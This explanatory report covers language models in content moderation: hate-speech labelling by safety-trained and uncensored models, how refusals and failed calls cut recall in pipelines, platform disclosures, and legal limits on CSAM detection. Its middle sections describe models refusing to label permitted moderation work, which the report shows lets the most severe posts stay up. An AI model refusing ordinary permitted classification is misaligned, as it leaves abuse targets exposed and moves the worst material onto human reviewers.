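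Selvaganapathy and Nasim also assigned the models political personas, which are instructions to answer as someone with particular political views. The personas shifted the aligned models' labels less than those of the uncensored models. A platform that wants consistent decisions would prefer this stability. It could become a drawback if the platform's policy differs from the standards the model learned in training, because a model that is hard to sway with a persona may also be hard to sway with a policy. This is uncertain, since a written policy is a different kind of instruction from a persona.

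All the models had trouble with irony, and their performance differed markedly between target groups. They were also overconfident, so a confidence score of 95% is not enough reason for a platform to delete a post automatically.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of safety training. Uncensored models are often modified versions of open-weight models, and the modification can change more than refusals. The models compared may also differ in size, family and general quality of training. Selvaganapathy and Nasim interpret the difference as an effect of "censorship-as-deployed", meaning the complete models as people use them, and not of safety alignment alone. The comparison is still useful to a team choosing between two available models. To measure the effect of safety training, researchers would have to train two copies of the same base model, differing only in safety training, and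 test both on the same posts.

### Do stronger guardrails produce more neutral labels?

Rogers and Zhang (2025), in *A bias towards neutrality?*, suggest that safety training makes labels more neutral. They studied stance (which side a post takes) rather than hate speech, using posts on the Chinese platform Weibo about the war between Russia and Ukraine. In earlier work, GPT-3.5 had labelled most of the posts neutral, while experts who read them closely found most pro-Russian.

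For the new study, Rogers and Zhang gave the same posts and prompt to four open-weight models whose guardrails they could already rank from an earlier test. In that test, the models had to complete phrases such as "Why are older men" for more than 170 social groups. Llama-2 refused most often, followed by Mistral, Qwen-1.5 and Falcon. All four models labelled most of the Weibo posts neutral. Llama-2 used that label most often, and the others followed in the same order as before.

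This is weak evidence that guardrails caused the neutral labels. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match exactly by chance one time in 24, and the differences in labelling were small. Falcon readily completed offensive stereotypes, yet it gave neutral labels almost as often as the other models. If guardrails were the main cause, Falcon should have given far fewer.

The prompt may explain more of the result. It described neutral posts as those that give factual updates without assigning blame. One disputed post reported the capture of a Ukrainian who had insulted the mother of a dead Russian soldier. The experts called it pro-Russian because it belonged to a wider campaign against Ukraine's military and government, but on its own it looks like a factual update. Even a model without safety training could label it neutral by following the prompt. Rogers and Zhang accept that a different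 prompt might bring the models' labels closer to the experts'.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) found a similar drift in three small open-weight models tested on tweets. In the reference labels, 67.5% of 280 tweets about abortion were against it. Zephyr labeled 27.9% of them that way, and Mistral and Qwen2.5 each labeled 43.9%. All three used the neutral label too often with every prompt Kotte tried, though the size of the error varied.

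On hate speech, the models erred in different directions. Kotte used 500 tweets, 43% of them hateful according to the reference labels:

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Harmless tweets labelled hateful | Estimated share of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 43.0% |
| Mistral | 5.1% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 6.5% | 53.3% | 70.6% |

Mistral's recall was about 95%, but its precision was about 54%. A moderation team using it would flag nearly all the hateful tweets and almost as many harmless ones. Zephyr's estimate of the share of hateful tweets was exactly right, but only because its errors cancelled out. It missed about 68 of the 215 hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 68 of the 285 harmless ones. On a separate test of offensive language, Zephyr missed 72.9% of the offensive tweets, so a researcher who checked only its hate speech total would have been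 wrong to trust it.

Kotte also tried adding a reminder about safety and fairness, describing the model as a labelling function instead of an assistant, and letting it reason briefly before answering. None of these changes worked for all three models. Brief reasoning cut the share of hateful tweets that Zephyr missed from 31.6% to 20.2%, but slightly increased the share missed by the other two.

Kotte does not attribute the opposite errors to safety training, because the models also differ in their base models and training data. The three models are also old and small. *Don't Go To Extremes* (2024) had already reported over-flagging in LLaMA-2-7b and Mixtral.

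GPT-5 still over-flags some text. *ParsHate* (2026), a benchmark of hate speech in Persian, found that it sometimes labelled neutral metaphors as hateful. Versions of Llama-3 and Gemma-3 trained specifically for the task had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall, here out of 100) of 84 on explicit hate, but only 3 and 6 on implicit hate. GPT-5 appeared to do better than these smaller models on implicit hate, which made up 22% of the hateful posts it missed, compared with 31% for the Llama model. These shares are not miss rates, however, and GPT-5's share would also fall if it missed more of the explicit posts.

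The two findings may be connected. To label the caption about refugees correctly, a model has to treat the metaphor "vermin" as an insult. The same tendency to classify metaphors as contemptuous could lead it to flag harmless ones as hate speech.

### One set of sentences, seven systems

The choice of system can affect the result as much as whether it has safety training. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared how seven systems scored more than 1.3 million sentences built from interchangeable parts. A hateful sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups, and continued with a phrase such as "are a plague on society". Most also contained a call for hostility or violence. The phrases were the same for every group, so if a system's scores differed between groups, the group's name caused the difference.

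Four of the systems were general language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The others were moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. On a scale from 0 to 1, the systems' average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service.

The systems disagreed more about some groups than others. Sentences attacking "woke people" received an average score of 0.417 from OpenAI's moderation service and 0.943 from Mistral's. Scores for attacks on Christians ranged from 0.588 to 0.970. The systems agreed more about attacks based on sexual orientation, race and gender, and scored them higher, averaging 0.77 to 0.82. The average was 0.56 for groups defined by education and 0.50 for interest groups such as animal rights activists.

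These differences are not all errors. Many hate speech policies protect people on the basis of race or religion but not hobbies or opinions, and a system that follows such a policy should give a lower score to an attack on animal rights activists. The scores also measure different things. The language models rated severity from 1 to 10, with 5 defined as moderate hate speech, while the two moderation services reported a confidence score for whether a sentence broke a rule. A mild insult could correctly receive a low severity score and a high confidence score. Comparing groups within one system is therefore safer than comparing the average scores of two systems.

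The systems disagreed more basically about sentences that combined praise with a slur, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude scored the sentences between 0.855 and 0.998, while OpenAI's moderation service scored them between 0.018 and 0.142. Either could be right, depending on whether a platform bans the slur itself or only its use as an attack. Praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan raises the same issue without a slur. Mistral's moderation service scored it above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it only 0.03 even though many platforms would want to remove it.

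Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition of hate speech because they wanted to measure each model's own standard. In a preliminary test, though, they tried ten prompts on 1,000 sentences, varying the instructions and the definitions of hate speech. Each model's answers stayed almost the same from prompt to prompt, and the models still disagreed with one another. This gives some reason to doubt that a written policy would reduce the disagreement.

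That seems to conflict with *Case as Judge*, which found that small changes in a policy's wording could change a model's decision. The results may differ because most of the constructed sentences are blatant, so rewording the prompt has little effect on them, whereas real posts include many borderline cases.

Refusals also affected this study. Mistral Large often refused to score sentences containing slurs, so its averages for the groups those slurs target are less reliable. Fasching and Lelkes measured disagreement between systems, and a system can disagree with all the others and still be right. They are now comparing the scores with human perceptions of hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

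### When does safety training help?

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect an uncensored model to label hate speech better. Safety-trained models did somewhat better in the one direct comparison, perhaps because training a model to decline requests for hate speech also gives it practice in recognising it. But developers who invest in safety training may also do the rest of the training better, and nobody has yet separated the two effects.

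Safety training is most likely to help when a post is openly hateful and the platform's policy resembles the developer's rules. It is most likely to cause problems when hateful words or symbols serve another purpose, as in satire, condemnation or a historical photograph. The model may then refuse to label the post, or label it hateful because of the words it contains. Models may also label too many posts neutral, but this risk applies mainly to classifying political stance, and the evidence that safety training causes it is limited.

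Aligned models can lose their accuracy advantage if they refuse to label too many posts. Suppose the figures in Selvaganapathy and Nasim's comparison, 69.0% for aligned and 64.1% for uncensored, exclude refusals, and the uncensored model never refuses. An aligned model that refused more than about 7% of posts would then label fewer posts correctly overall. The small models in the German competition refused far less often than that, but GPT-5 refused far more often on pictures with text until the researchers changed how they presented the task.

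## What happens to a moderation pipeline when the model gives no answer?

When a language model returns a refusal or an error instead of a label, the service has to leave the post up, take it down, try again, or ask another model or a person. If its engineers didn't plan for this case, the post will probably stay up, because most moderation software acts only when it receives a violation label.

These failures matter more than rare, random ones would, because the posts a service most needs to catch are the most likely to come back without a label. Azure's filter blocks the most severe text, and the posts that models refused in Im and colleagues' tests tended to be more toxic than average.

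### A worked example

Suppose a social network receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 10,000 violate its policy. Its model refuses to classify 8% of the violating posts and 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but 8% is well within the range of refusal rates in the previous section.

| | Violating posts | Harmless posts | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
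| No answer | 800 | 990 | 1,790 |
| Answered | 9,200 | 989,010 | 998,210 |

Only 1,790 calls fail, or 0.18%. Suppose the model catches 90% of the violating posts it answers, or 8,280. If the network leaves the failed posts up, it catches 8,280 of the 10,000 violating posts, so its recall is 82.8% instead of the 90% it would have had without refusals. If the same 1,790 failures had been spread randomly across all posts, only about 18 would have involved violating posts, and recall would have been 89.8%.

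The general formula is

recall = *r*(1 − *f*) + *hf*

where *r* is the model's recall on the posts it answers, *f* is the share of violating posts that get no answer, and *h* is the share of those that the service catches in some other way. Here *r* is 0.9, *f* is 0.08 and *h* is 0. The overall failure rate of 0.18% does not appear in the formula at all, so a low one is no guarantee of good recall.

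About 45% of the failed posts (800 of 1,790) are violating, compared with 1% of all posts. A failed call is therefore fairly strong evidence that a post is violating. If the network sends all 1,790 to human reviewers, the share of violating posts that it catches or reviews rises to 90.8%, and the reviewers also check 990 harmless posts.

These figures weight every violating post equally. If the 800 unanswered posts include most of the death threats, the 7.2-point drop understates the damage.

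### Why the loss is easy to miss

A team that watches its overall failure rate will see 0.18%, which looks like ordinary network trouble. If the team measures accuracy only on the posts the model answered, it will find that the model catches 90% of violations, as it did in testing.

Testing may not reveal the problem either. At DoorDash, a team can run a new prompt on past content and have a person mark each result right or wrong. Pereira considers about 1,000 examples enough, partly because people became careless when asked to label more. But 1,000 random posts from the worked example would include about ten violating posts and produce about two failed calls, which would be easy to overlook. A test on 500 violating posts would produce about 40 refusals.

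Small projects have the same difficulty. For *Building an LLM-Powered Content Moderation Bot in the Classroom*, Grossman, Mensah and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 students from a Stanford University course on trust and safety. The students had used language models to build bots that moderate particular kinds of harmful content on Discord, a chat service. They described the models as highly accurate, often more so than they had expected, and when a student and a model disagreed, a closer look frequently supported the model. They also complained that the models were too sensitive to the wording of the prompt and had trouble with context.

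This is encouraging about the labels that models do give, but it is weaker evidence about whole systems because it rests on the impressions of 16 people who had each built a bot for one kind of content. If a bot takes no action when a call fails, the result looks the same as if it had judged the message harmless, so its builder could easily overlook refusals unless the software recorded them.

Layers of moderation make failures somewhat easier to see. According to Pereira's blog post, in DoorDash's first design a free moderation service cleared about 90% of messages, a fast language model checked the rest, and a slower, more precise one scored the 0.2% that still looked doubtful. After several months the company had about 10 million data points, which it used to train the small in-house model that now checks messages first.

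Suppose the network in the example also had a cheap first layer that cleared 90% of posts, none of them violating. The language model would receive the other 100,000 posts and still refuse 800 violating ones. It would also refuse between 90 and 990 harmless ones, depending on how many of the harmless posts that provoke refusals the first layer passed on to it. The model's failure rate would be between 0.9% and 1.8%, five to ten times the figure for the whole system, although the number of missed violations would be the same.

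But a failure in one layer can also affect another. Pereira explains in *After It Works* that DoorDash now trains its cheap classifier on the language model's judgements. If a company did this and left out the posts its language model had refused to classify, the cheap classifier would train on too few examples of the worst content. If the software recorded those posts as safe, the classifier would learn to approve similar posts, which would then never reach the language model.

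Missing answers can also distort a platform's statistics. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company was using AI to help measure prevalence (how common violating content is) and that its next reports would reflect this. In the example, a team that estimated prevalence from the answered posts alone would get 0.92% instead of 1%, even if the model labelled them all correctly. A platform could then report a fall in hate speech when only its model's refusal rate had changed.

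### Five ways to handle a failed call

The table shows the results of applying each method to the 1,790 failed posts, assuming that a retry succeeds half the time, that the second model answers every post but catches only 80% of the violating ones, and that human reviewers make no mistakes.

| What the network does with a failed post | Violating posts caught or reviewed | Who bears most of the cost |
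|---|---|---|
| Allows it | 82.8% | People the post attacks |
| Removes it | 90.8% | Authors of 990 harmless posts |
| Retries once, then allows it | 86.4% | People the post attacks, though fewer of them |
| Passes it to a second model | 89.2% | Users whose posts a different standard decides |
| Sends it to a person | 90.8% | Reviewers, who see a concentrated stream of abuse |

Allowing posts that the model fails to classify is the cheapest method, but it spreads the harm unevenly. The models that Im and colleagues tested refused more often when a post attacked people for their nationality or religion, so these groups would see more of the abuse that stays up. People can also exploit this policy by working out which phrases make the model refuse and adding one to a post to keep it up. More offensive phrases might work better.

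Removing failed posts closes that loophole, but more than half of the removals in the example would be mistakes. The harmless posts that provoke refusals are also a skewed sample, likely to include those of a refugee charity that shows the public its hate mail, a historian with a photograph of a swastika and a survivor who describes an assault. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (2025), from the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), cites research showing that language models are more likely to unfairly flag content from minority communities or activist groups. Removal by default would add to those errors. Appeals would also need a human reviewer, since the same model might refuse the post again.

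A retry works best when the failure had nothing to do with the post, such as a server outage. A filter that has just scored a text as severe will probably give it the same score a second later. The network may do better to change the prompt, since presenting the task differently sharply reduced GPT-5's refusals. In the meantime, it has to decide whether to show the post, so delay harms either the author, whose post is hidden, or the target, who is left exposed to it.

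Pereira explains that each team using DoorDash's platform specifies the answer format it wants and how many times the system should retry when a model's reply does not fit. If the last attempt also fails, the team's software receives a structured error instead of an answer. This design was built for unreliable output in general, but it should also catch a refusal written in ordinary prose, which would normally break the format. It would not catch a refusal in the right format, such as a score of 0 for everything.

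A team can also specify a backup prompt or model. When DoorDash's own servers fail, it switches from its in-house model to an outside moderation service, which Pereira describes as "slower, but it's better than nothing". This works well for outages, but refusals are harder to handle because two models with similar safety training may decline to classify the same posts. Even if the second model answers, it may apply a different standard, as the systems that Fasching and Lelkes compared did. Two users could then post much the same thing and get different decisions because the first model refused to classify only one of the posts.

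Human review gives the best result in the example, and at one minute per reviewed post it would take about 30 hours for every million posts. But reviewers also miss violations, and if they caught only 90% of those sent to them, the network would be back at 90% recall. Nearly half the posts in their queue would violate the policy, probably in the worst way. When models refuse, people therefore have to do the most harmful part of the work that the models were meant to spare them.

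Human review may also come too late. At DoorDash, the customer and courier are in contact for 6 to 40 minutes, and the company wants every chat message checked before delivery. It sends severe or repeated offences to human safety agents, who can suspend or remove accounts, but no one could read every doubtful message in time. A messaging service therefore needs an automatic default for messages the model fails to classify. Holding back such a message may prevent a customer from telling the courier which door to use, but delivering it may expose the courier to a threat.

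A social network has more options. It could retry once with a different prompt, try a second model, and send whatever is left to a person, hiding the post or showing it to fewer people until then. How many posts reach a person would depend on how often both models refuse the same ones, which the network can measure. It should also keep the filter's scores where the provider supplies them. A post that Azure blocked for high-severity hate should go near the front of the queue, while the network can probably just resubmit one that timed out.

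### What platforms have disclosed

No platform appears to publish how often its language models refuse or fail to return a usable answer. DoorDash and Meta have both released figures on how well their systems work, but these would reveal little about missing answers.

Pereira said in the talk that incidents driven by verbal abuse fell by roughly 50%, which is DoorDash's main figure. The company prefers counting incidents to measuring model accuracy because incidents reflect harm to people. That is sensible, and the count also includes the effects of failed model calls. However, the figure compares incidents before and after the launch, so other changes at the company could account for some of the fall.

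The 50% in the blog post refers only to incidents of low or medium severity. DoorDash gives no result for severe messages, which the model is most likely to refuse. The company often learns of a miss only when a case reaches a safety agent, who reports that a message got through. This is how Pereira's team discovered that its first layer was passing abusive messages that used abbreviations. If a threat got through because the language model refused to score it, the company would find out the same way, after somebody had received it.

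In May 2025 Meta reported that language models were beginning to do better than people in "select policy areas" (WYSU, 2025). It was also using them to clear some posts that it was "highly confident" broke no rules (WBHM, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). A missing answer does little harm in that role, because a post the model cannot clear can stay in the queue for human review.

The risk grows when the model replaces the human reviewer. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over work such as "repetitive reviews of graphic content", and that the company would rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) confirmed that the new tools use large language models. A general-purpose model is likely to refuse to review graphic content, though Meta can adapt its own models to the job.

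Before Meta lets a model make real decisions, it compares the model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. The model must meet accuracy benchmarks, which Meta has not published. If testers leave out posts for which the model gives no decision, a model could pass by answering only the easier ones.

By June 2026, language models had replaced about half of human review requests at Meta, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, summarising a Financial Times report. Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. In its tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. One employee objected that the models still removed harmless posts and that such a fast rollout needed more oversight.

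Meta had been using Google's Gemini for some of this work and told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. A company that runs its own model can decide which filters apply, including types that Google does not let ordinary customers turn off. The switch may therefore have reduced failed calls, but it could equally have changed which posts fail, and the published averages would not show that change.

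Sending failed posts to human reviewers also requires enough reviewers. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts a Guardian investigation in which Meta employees described "skeleton teams", some with half or two-thirds of their former staff. They said that the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and that users found it harder than before to get mistakes corrected. Meta denied that its moderation was dysfunctional and repeated the 13% and 10% figures. Both accounts can be true, because AI systems can make fewer mistakes on average while there are still too few people to deal with the posts they handle badly.

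Meta publishes one error rate for all its enforcement. It estimates that it mistakenly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Because this is a share of all content, not of removals, a low rate can still mean a very large number of mistakes. For example, 0.1% of 200 billion posts is 200 million. In the worked example, a network that removed every failed post would wrongly delete 990 posts in a million. If it made no other mistakes, its error rate would be 0.099%, still below 0.1%.

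The figure also covers only wrongful removals, so it would not change if Meta left up every post that its models refused to label. Meta disclosed a bug that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period in the last quarter of 2025. A fault that briefly left violating posts unlabelled would be harder to spot, since few authors complain when their posts stay up.

### The Oversight Board's consultation

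The Oversight Board has been pressing Meta for more information since the March announcement. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, its co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, better explanations to users and less exposure of reviewers to odious material. They also asked Meta to publish the results of its testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) and to hold regular audits based on how the models actually perform.

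On October 1, 2026 the Board opened a public consultation to prepare guidance for the whole industry. The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for comments on six subjects:

- how moderation with language models compares with older classifiers and human review;
- how to design large systems, including how to route content and when to pass it to a person;
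- how to let models use context without introducing bias or invented facts;
- how models perform in languages with little training data, and on images, audio and video;
- what to tell users about the process, and how appeals should work;
- how to test and audit the systems.

Refusals and failed calls are not on the list or among the risks that the Board names. Those risks, which include bias, invented facts and trouble with sarcasm, humour and coded language, are all ways of giving a wrong answer. Respondents who think of the problem of missing answers could most naturally raise it under routing or auditing.

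CyberWell (2026), a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, sent a response focusing on context, the places where abuse appears (such as comments, usernames and audio), and accounts with large followings. One example is an AI-generated Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz. The text over it reads "6 million", followed by a juice box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews".

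A model that doesn't know the code might treat a video like this as a tasteless joke about juice, while one that recognises Hitler and Auschwitz might refuse to describe it at all. Better knowledge of coded language would fix the misreading but might make refusals more common.

CyberWell's concern about large accounts also applies when the model gives no answer. A post from someone with two million followers can reach many people before a reviewer opens it, so a service that leaves unclassified posts up should review those with the widest reach first.

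The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will draw on it for the final report, so it is better placed than most outsiders to ask for the missing figure. It would need separate failure rates for violating and harmless posts, broken down by policy and language, because an overall rate would not be enough, as the worked example shows. To calculate those rates, people would have to label a sample of the posts the model failed to label.

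## Can general-purpose models help with child sexual abuse material?

General-purpose models can help with the text in child sexual abuse cases, such as chat logs and case files, but narrower tools handle most of the image analysis. Possessing the images is a crime in most countries, so developers cannot freely gather them to train or test a model, and outsiders cannot check the developers' figures. A researcher can collect a thousand hateful posts and count how often a model refuses to label them, but almost nobody is allowed to do the same with CSAM.

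### Possession and reporting

US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The statute uses the older term "child pornography" and defines it as a visual depiction of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. Online providers must report apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they learn of it, but they have no general duty to search for it. NCMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* explains that sharing the material online traumatises the victim again each time.

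A provider can label, block or ignore a hateful post. But if it learns that a customer has uploaded an image of child sexual abuse, it has illegal material on its servers and must report it. OpenAI said in September 2025 that its child safety team reports all instances of CSAM to NCMEC, including uploads and requests, and immediately bans the accounts involved. The stated policy makes no exception for moderators or police.

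When a user of a product built on OpenAI's models tries to upload or generate abusive material, OpenAI warns the developer and gives it a chance to ban that user. If the problem persists, OpenAI bans the developer. A social network that sent all its users' images to OpenAI for moderation could therefore receive a steady stream of warnings. In its CSAM guidance, OpenAI recommends that developers attach a scrambled code for the end user, called a "safety identifier", to each request, so that one person's misuse is less likely to disrupt access for the whole organisation.

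OpenAI also blocks requests from users who upload CSAM and ask the model to describe it in detail. An investigator may need such a description for a case report, but an offender may want it as sexual material. To block these requests, OpenAI checks uploads with hash matching and Thorn's classifier. This block is easier to defend than a refusal to label a hateful post. The Model Spec usually allows a model to transform text because the user already has it, but a detailed description of an abusive image is new sexual content about a child.

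### Testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

In the same statement, OpenAI concluded that it is "illegal to red team AI models with CSAM—even simulated". A developer therefore cannot upload abusive images to test whether its safeguards catch them. It also cannot try to make an image model produce them, because a successful test would create an illegal image. Thorn offers child-safety red teaming to AI companies, so some testing is possible, presumably with prompts and outputs that stay within the law.

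American law on wholly computer-generated images is less settled than OpenAI's summary suggests. The Supreme Court struck down a broad ban on "virtual" child pornography in 2002, and Congress passed a narrower one in 2003. Few companies would want to test the limits of that law in court, especially since a generated image may show a real child's face.

OpenAI wants legislators to make testing easier. It supported a New York bill, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, which would protect companies that responsibly report CSAM and work to detect and classify it. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asked US states to make clear that their CSAM laws cover AI-generated material, while encouraging serious safety work by responsible providers. State laws can remove only some of the legal barriers to testing, because the federal ban would still apply to a tester in New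 York.

In the UK it is already illegal to create, possess or distribute abusive images made with AI. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence covers programs and services made or adapted to create abusive images. According to the government's factsheet on the Act, it targets offenders who optimise models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. People charged with the offence have a defence if they can prove they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime. A safety team might be able to use that defence, but only after being charged.

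The Act's Technology Testing Defence should give testers more certainty. It lets ministers permit organisations to possess image generators for an appropriate purpose, such as finding out what the models can do. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says "authorised testers" could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds and assesses abusive images online. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that these testers could check models before release, and that some campaigners argued more was needed.

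An organisation gets this protection only when ministers give it permission. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act*, a law firm's guide for police forces, the Act was not fully in force in July 2026 and some parts depended on further regulations. The image-generator offence was still not in force in August. A developer planning a test in Britain would need to confirm that the defence is in force and that its own permission covers the test.

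The British reform is about models that create abusive images. To test whether a model can recognise such images, a developer needs a collection of real ones with reliable labels, which the government's description of the new power does not clearly allow. Developers still depend on the few bodies that are allowed to hold this material, such as NCMEC or the British police.

Researchers have more legal freedom to test models on text than on images. A chat log in which an adult grooms a child is normally not CSAM under the US federal definition unless it contains images, although obscenity law can apply to some writing. When a model refuses to read such a log, the cause is more likely to be the developer's policy and training than the ban on possessing CSAM.

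### Known files, new images and conversations

Britain's border checks show the value of hash matching and its main weakness. The country's Child Abuse Image Database holds millions of files found by police. Officers can scan a phone against it in about 15 seconds and get an alert if the phone contains known material, without having to see the material. But the scan misses any images the police haven't already found, including new ones made by the phone's owner.

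AI image generators are making this weakness more serious. IWF (2026) identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. It put 65% of them in its most extreme category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI. The counts include only videos the charity found, so better detection could account for some of the rise.

Dedicated classifiers exist for this new material. Google's Content Safety API prioritizes previously unseen images and videos for human review, putting those most likely to be CSAM first. Google also offers CSAI Match for known video. Thorn's classifier also covers images and video. The version Thorn provides with the AI company Hive turns each file into an embedding, permanently deletes the file, and then classifies the embedding. According to Hive's *CSAM Detection*, this avoids storing any CSAM.

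These classifiers return a score or a priority instead of writing about an image, so they cannot refuse in words. They can still miss abuse or flag an innocent picture, and buyers usually have little idea how often this happens. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that an engineer typically cannot tell which approach a vendor uses. Some products are proxy systems, which infer abuse from signals such as a person's apparent age and miss images that lack those signals. Without published error rates, a team may choose the wrong threshold or employ too few reviewers.

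OpenAI's general moderation tool is no replacement for these dedicated CSAM detection products, and OpenAI warns developers not to use it as one. The tool checks text and images for several kinds of harmful content, but its "sexual/minors" category covers text only. A small company could easily miss this limit and conclude that an uploaded photo was safe because the tool returned no "sexual/minors" flag, when the tool had never checked the photo for child sexual abuse.

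Language models are better suited to conversations. Suppose an adult talks to a 12-year-old about a game for three weeks, then asks whether her parents check her phone, suggests another app, and offers her a gift. No single message is explicit, so a classifier that scores one message at a time might pass all of them. A model that reads the whole exchange can detect the order of events and the age difference, and flag the relevant messages for a reviewer.

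Azure's filter blocks grooming and any reference to underage sex unless Microsoft lets the customer switch it off, and Google's protections against child exploitation are always on. If a child-protection team uses these services through an ordinary account, the filter may therefore block the messages that prove the offence, even if it lets the early ones through.

Thorn sells a dedicated text classifier, which is one alternative. It can score messages, but a detective with 40,000 of them also needs to know who said what and when.

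### OpenAI's image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new image classifier, warnings in ChatGPT and tools for police. Organisations that OpenAI approves can use the classifier for free through its API. OpenAI also published the first model card for a CSAM classifier. Model cards, which are common elsewhere in AI, explain how developers built a model, how well it works and where it fails.

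NCMEC's help solved part of the data problem. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, a review by Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), explains that the partnership let OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases. The model card (OpenAI, 2026) also covers deduplication, the removal of repeated images. Offenders copy and trade the same pictures, so near-copies of one picture could end up in both the training data and the test data, and the classifier could then score well just by memorizing it.

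The classifier's two main signals are whether an image is likely to be CSAM and whether that CSAM may be AI-generated. OpenAI describes it as the first broadly available classifier with a specific signal for AI-generated material. Google also has systems that automatically tag AI-generated CSAM, and announced them together with more tools for police.

The second signal could help investigators decide where to look first, since a photograph may show a child who is in danger now. But putting every image with a high AI score at the back of the queue would be risky. Offenders also generate images of real children they know and use the images for grooming and blackmail. A mistakenly high AI score on a real photograph could also delay a rescue.

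To get access, an organisation must be able to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) describes how small organisations can meet this condition. ROOST makes free safety software, and its program Coop connects the classifier to a review queue and a reporting system. According to ROOST, most reports to child safety hotlines come from a few companies, and thousands of other registered providers report too little or nothing. Free tools could help some of them start reporting.

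The condition makes sense because an organisation that finds CSAM has to act on it. But the condition may also exclude a university team that wants to measure the classifier's errors but doesn't run a service or report to NCMEC.

### Precision in a test and in real use

OpenAI evaluated the classifier both offline, on a fixed set of labelled images, and online, on images that users uploaded. According to ROOST, the model card explains why precision can differ greatly between the two. The main reason is how rare abusive images are in ordinary traffic. Precision depends on this rate as well as on the classifier:

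precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *a*(1 − *p*))

Here *r* is recall, *a* is the share of harmless images that the classifier wrongly flags, and *p* is the share of all images that are abusive. Take an invented classifier that finds 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. On a test set that is half abusive, its precision is 99.9%. On a service where one image in 10,000 is abusive, its precision is about 8%:

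| | Test set of 2,000 images | Service with 1,000,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive images | 1,000 | 100 |
| Abusive images flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Harmless images flagged | 1 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 99.9% | about 8% |

The classifier is equally good in both columns. A company that read only the test result would expect almost no false alarms, but it would have to find reviewers for about 1,090 images, most of them harmless. If it reported or banned people automatically, most of the people it accused would be innocent.

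OpenAI's main result, based on user uploads, was that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images and find about as many abusive ones. This result only compares two tools on OpenAI's traffic, so it does not measure how much abuse both missed. The two tools could also have found different abusive images, even though the totals were similar.

Recall is very hard to measure on live traffic. In the example above, the classifier misses 10 abusive images in a million. To find those 10, people would have to look through nearly a million images that the classifier labeled harmless, most of them private. An offline test avoids this, but it uses images from past cases, which may look different from abuse that nobody has found yet.

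Three companies tested the classifier early. Newsroom America reports one result from each:

| Company | Result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| fal, which hosts image and video generators | Reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as new CSAM | How many abusive images the classifier missed, and how good its lower-confidence flags were |
| invideo AI, which makes video software | One in four flagged cases led to a ban | Whether the other three were innocent, or broke a rule that carries a lighter penalty |
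| SafetyKit, which sells moderation tools | The classifier detected 90% of cases of drawings or animations that sexualise children | How well it detects photographs, and how many innocent drawings it flagged |

The fal figure measures precision, SafetyKit's measures recall, and the ban rate measures neither. They come from different companies and probably very different mixes of images, so it would be wrong to combine them and say that the classifier has 72% precision and 90% recall. fal's figure is the most useful of the three because people checked the flags. But a photo-sharing service for families should not expect 72% precision, since it probably has a much lower share of abusive images than a company that hosts image generators.

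### Which children the classifier misses

The model card also breaks the results down by the estimated age, race and sex of the children. The main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test. At these rates, the classifier would be roughly 2.5 to 4 times as likely to miss an abusive image tagged as showing a Black child as one tagged with another racial group.

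Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI for publishing these figures and expect it to investigate the cause. No other vendor publishes comparable figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether rival classifiers are better or worse. A classifier trained on the British police database might have quite different gaps. The tags are also crude, because American racial categories do not measure appearance.

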